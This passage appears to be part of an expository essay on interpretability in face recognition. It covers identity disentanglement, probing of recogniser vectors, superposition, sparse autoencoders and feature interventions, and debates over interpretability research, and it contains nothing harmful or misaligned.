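*Face Identity Disentanglement via Latent Space Mapping* (Nitzan, Bermano and colleagues, 2020) takes the identity code from an existing face recogniser and trains a second encoder for pose, expression and lighting. A small network maps the two codes into the code space of StyleGAN, an existing face generator. The recogniser and StyleGAN stay fixed during training. The training images are 70,000 faces that StyleGAN generated, with no person appearing twice and no identity labels.

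When the two codes come from different pictures, the losses require the output to match one picture's identity vector and the other's facial landmarks. When both come from the same picture, the output must also match its pixels. Nitzan and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 pairs of real photographs. They measured identity with ArcFace, a recogniser they had not used in training. The average similarity between the output and the intended person was 0.60, compared with 0.20 for LORD. The head pose error was 9.7, compared with 13.3 for LORD. The comparison favours their method in some respects, because LORD had been trained on small, tightly cropped pictures from another dataset.

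Nitzan and colleagues do not require the two codes to exclude each other's information. The mapping network learns which information to use from each, so the recogniser's vector could contain pose and the second code could contain identity without making the swaps worse. Good swaps therefore show that the vector contains enough information to redraw a person, but not what else it contains or how the recogniser uses it.

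### What a recogniser keeps besides identity

Probes can answer the first of these questions. *Beyond identity* (Terhörst et al., 2020) tried to predict 113 attributes from the vectors of two face recognisers and predicted up to 74 of them accurately. Hairstyles, beards, accessories and age were among the easiest to predict, although a recogniser should be robust to all of them. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot et al., 2026) cites other work that found directions for pose, lighting and expression, and privacy methods designed to suppress sex, age and ethnicity in such vectors. This evidence conflicts with the common practice of treating a recogniser's vector as a code for identity alone.

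This is less surprising given how recognisers learn. Training requires photographs of one person to lie closer together than photographs of different people, but not to coincide, so differences in lighting can remain as long as they are small compared with differences between people.

For the phone's owner, the size of the remaining difference matters more than a probe's accuracy. Recognisers usually compare vectors of length 1 by the cosine of the angle between them, which is

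1 − d²/2

for two vectors at distance d. If dim light moved her vector by 0.05, a probe might detect this every time, but the similarity to her vector in bright light would still be 0.999. If it moved the vector by 1, the similarity would be 0.5. A probe that reports only its accuracy can give the same result in both cases.

### More features than dimensions

PISCO's split assumes that a network's representation has at least as many dimensions as there are factors. The superposition hypothesis is that networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap slightly. This would explain why many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated things.

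Three features can share two numbers, for example, if their directions are 120° apart:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the first feature is present, the network's two numbers are (1, 0). Multiplying these by each direction gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and setting negative values to zero correctly leaves 1, 0 and 0. If the first two features are both present, the numbers are (0.5, 0.87), and the same procedure gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The right features appear, but at half their strength. Superposition therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. Someone looking at only the first number would see it change with all three features.

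A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such features. An ordinary autoencoder compresses its input into fewer numbers. As *Position* (2025) explains, a sparse one can use more numbers than the input has, but only a few of them may be non-zero at a time. In one common version, it takes a network's internal numbers x, computes a code z, and minimises

‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zₙ|,

where each column of D is the direction of one feature. The second term pushes most of the code to zero. Researchers then look at the pictures that activate a feature most strongly and try to name what they have in common.

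### Whether this repeats older work

Some researchers in AI safety have criticised work on polysemantic neurons and superposition for largely repeating disentanglement research under new names. Researchers were already using the word "entanglement" for mixed representations in 2012. According to the critics, the later work cited little of this literature, and its new vocabulary divided people who were studying the same problem. They also complain that safety researchers mostly analyse networks that are already trained and seldom train networks to be easier to understand, although disentanglement research has produced useful methods for doing so.

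One reply is that separate groups often use different words for similar ideas, and that a second perspective can help. Critics would have a stronger case if they could point to an older paper with the same experiments. A more specific reply is that polysemantic neurons and superposition are different. A neuron can respond to several factors just because the axes are rotated, as in the code for car and camera angle rotated by 45 degrees. Rotating the axes back gives each factor its own number. No rotation can do this when two numbers encode three features. Disentanglement research nearly always assumes a small number of factors, so its methods address only the easier problem of rotated axes.

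This second reply is convincing about superposition, but much of the objection still holds for polysemantic neurons in general. The reply also doesn't establish how often networks have more features than dimensions.

The two kinds of research also aim for different codes:

| | Disentangled code | Sparse autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Learns from | pictures | numbers inside a trained network |
| Typical size | few numbers, ten in the large study by Locatello and colleagues | thousands |
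| Numbers in use for one picture | most of them | a small fraction |
| Main assumption | a few factors, often independent | many features, few present at once |

On Cars3D, a disentangled code would represent the 24 camera directions with one number. A sparse code might instead have 24 features, one per direction, with exactly one active in any picture. People could read this code easily, but it would be poor by the standards of disentanglement research. Each feature holds only 0.25 bits of information about the direction, and all 24 hold the same amount, so the mutual information gap is zero. The features also depend on one another, because when one is active the other 23 are not. Their total correlation is 24 × 0.25 − 4.6, or about 1.4 bits, which FactorVAE would penalise.

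The fields share the problem that the data may not determine the answer. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) shows theoretically that different training runs are likely to produce different features, and proposes changes that make the results more stable. In *Diverse Dictionary Learning*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) treat sparse autoencoders and the recovery of hidden factors as versions of one problem. They doubt that the linear sum Dz can capture the nonlinear structure inside large networks. Their theorems guarantee only partial recovery in general, but require neither linearity nor paired images.

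### Sparse features in face recognition

Finding a feature with a plausible name is only the first step in explaining a model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) requires a mechanistic explanation to predict what happens on new examples and to be testable by changing something inside the model. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) sets similar requirements for vision models. Researchers often haven't met these requirements. *Concept-SAE* (2025) describes the use of sparse autoencoders in vision as largely passive, because researchers check afterwards whether a feature fits a concept but seldom test what the concept does in the model.

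Todorov and colleagues do intervene. They trained sparse autoencoders on about 17 million vectors from each of four face recognisers. Each vector has 512 numbers, and the sparse code has 8,192 features, of which about 32 are active for any face. To find a feature for a phrase such as "bald person", they used CLIP to select 1,024 pictures that fit the phrase and 1,024 that don't. They then scored each feature by how much more often it was active in the first set:

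S = (share of fitting pictures where it is active) − (share of other pictures where it is active).

They kept a feature only if CLIP also matched the phrase to at least 80% of the 10,000 faces that activated the feature most strongly.

The intervention adds the feature's direction d, scaled to length 1, to a face's vector x:

x′ = (x + αd) / ‖x + αd‖,

where α sets the strength. A separate network then draws a face from the changed vector, and CLIP judges it using different phrases from those that selected the feature. At α = 0.4, the score for baldness rose by 0.28 to 0.53, depending on the recogniser. For one recogniser, Todorov and colleagues also tried four other concepts with two different drawing networks, and both networks changed the faces in the intended direction. The features are therefore not just an accident of one network's way of drawing.

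Editing glasses changed the original vector less than editing ethnicity did. At the strongest edits reached by at least a tenth of the test cases, CLIP's score for glasses rose by 0.93, and similarity to the original vector was 0.90. For "East Asian", the score rose by only 0.53, and the similarity fell to 0.76. This would be expected if glasses are mostly content and ethnicity is closer to identity, although neither feature came from training that separated identity from content.

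These tests show that the vectors contain baldness in a form that a drawing network can use, but they do not yet show that baldness affects whom the recogniser accepts. Todorov and colleagues also measured how often each recogniser rejected two photographs of the same person after they changed one of the vectors. The largest increase, from 0.23% to 0.73%, came from the most disruptive feature at α = 1. They take this small increase as evidence that the edits preserve identity.

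But adding any direction perpendicular to x at that strength reduces the edited vector's similarity to x from 1 to 1/√2, or 0.71. In 512 dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to x, so a meaningless edit would probably do about as little harm. A more informative test would take pairs of bald strangers whom the recogniser wrongly matches, remove the baldness feature from both vectors, and check whether it still matches them. The same test with lighting, on two photographs of the phone's owner, would answer her question.

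The sparse code also leaves out part of each vector. The cosine between the original vectors and their reconstructions was 0.77 to 0.83, so 31% to 41% of the squared length lies in directions the reconstruction misses. Explaining a match from the listed features alone could therefore leave out something that decided it. FaceMINT, an earlier method, reconstructs the vectors almost perfectly, but it uses 65,536 features with 200 or 400 active, which is a lot for a person to read.

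### Studying the network or its replacement

A sparse autoencoder, like a beta-VAE trained on the same photographs, is a separate network from the recogniser, so its features may not be the recogniser's. Its features are still much better evidence about the recogniser than the beta-VAE's are, because it learns from the recogniser's internal activations and would change if the recogniser changed. But they also depend on the training run and on choices such as the size of the code.

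In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the AI company Goodfire, objects to studying such a replacement at all. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1, an early image network that supplied some of the best-known evidence for it. One of its neurons responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks this neuron detects a V shape common to both, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Cammarata also retrained the network with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and judged 99% to 100% of the neurons in its last layer easy to interpret. When the network had less capacity, its neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars instead of particular kinds, but did not combine unrelated things.

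If this holds for other image networks, people could study a recogniser's own neurons without needing a second model. The neurons might still be hard to name. "A V shape shared by cats and cars" is one feature, but few people would have thought of it as a concept, so it could be perfectly clean and still lack concept alignment. Others doubt the wider claim, which extends to large language models. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' mechanisms.

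Two of the largest interpretability groups have become less ambitious. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team has moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it can measure practical progress. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components. Lindsey attributes the shift largely to the needs of current safety work, such as catching unwanted behaviour as it happens, and the team now favours research likely to help within 18 months. Both groups mainly study large language models. A face recogniser is far smaller and its last step is a simple comparison of two vectors, so a fuller account of one may be easier to reach.
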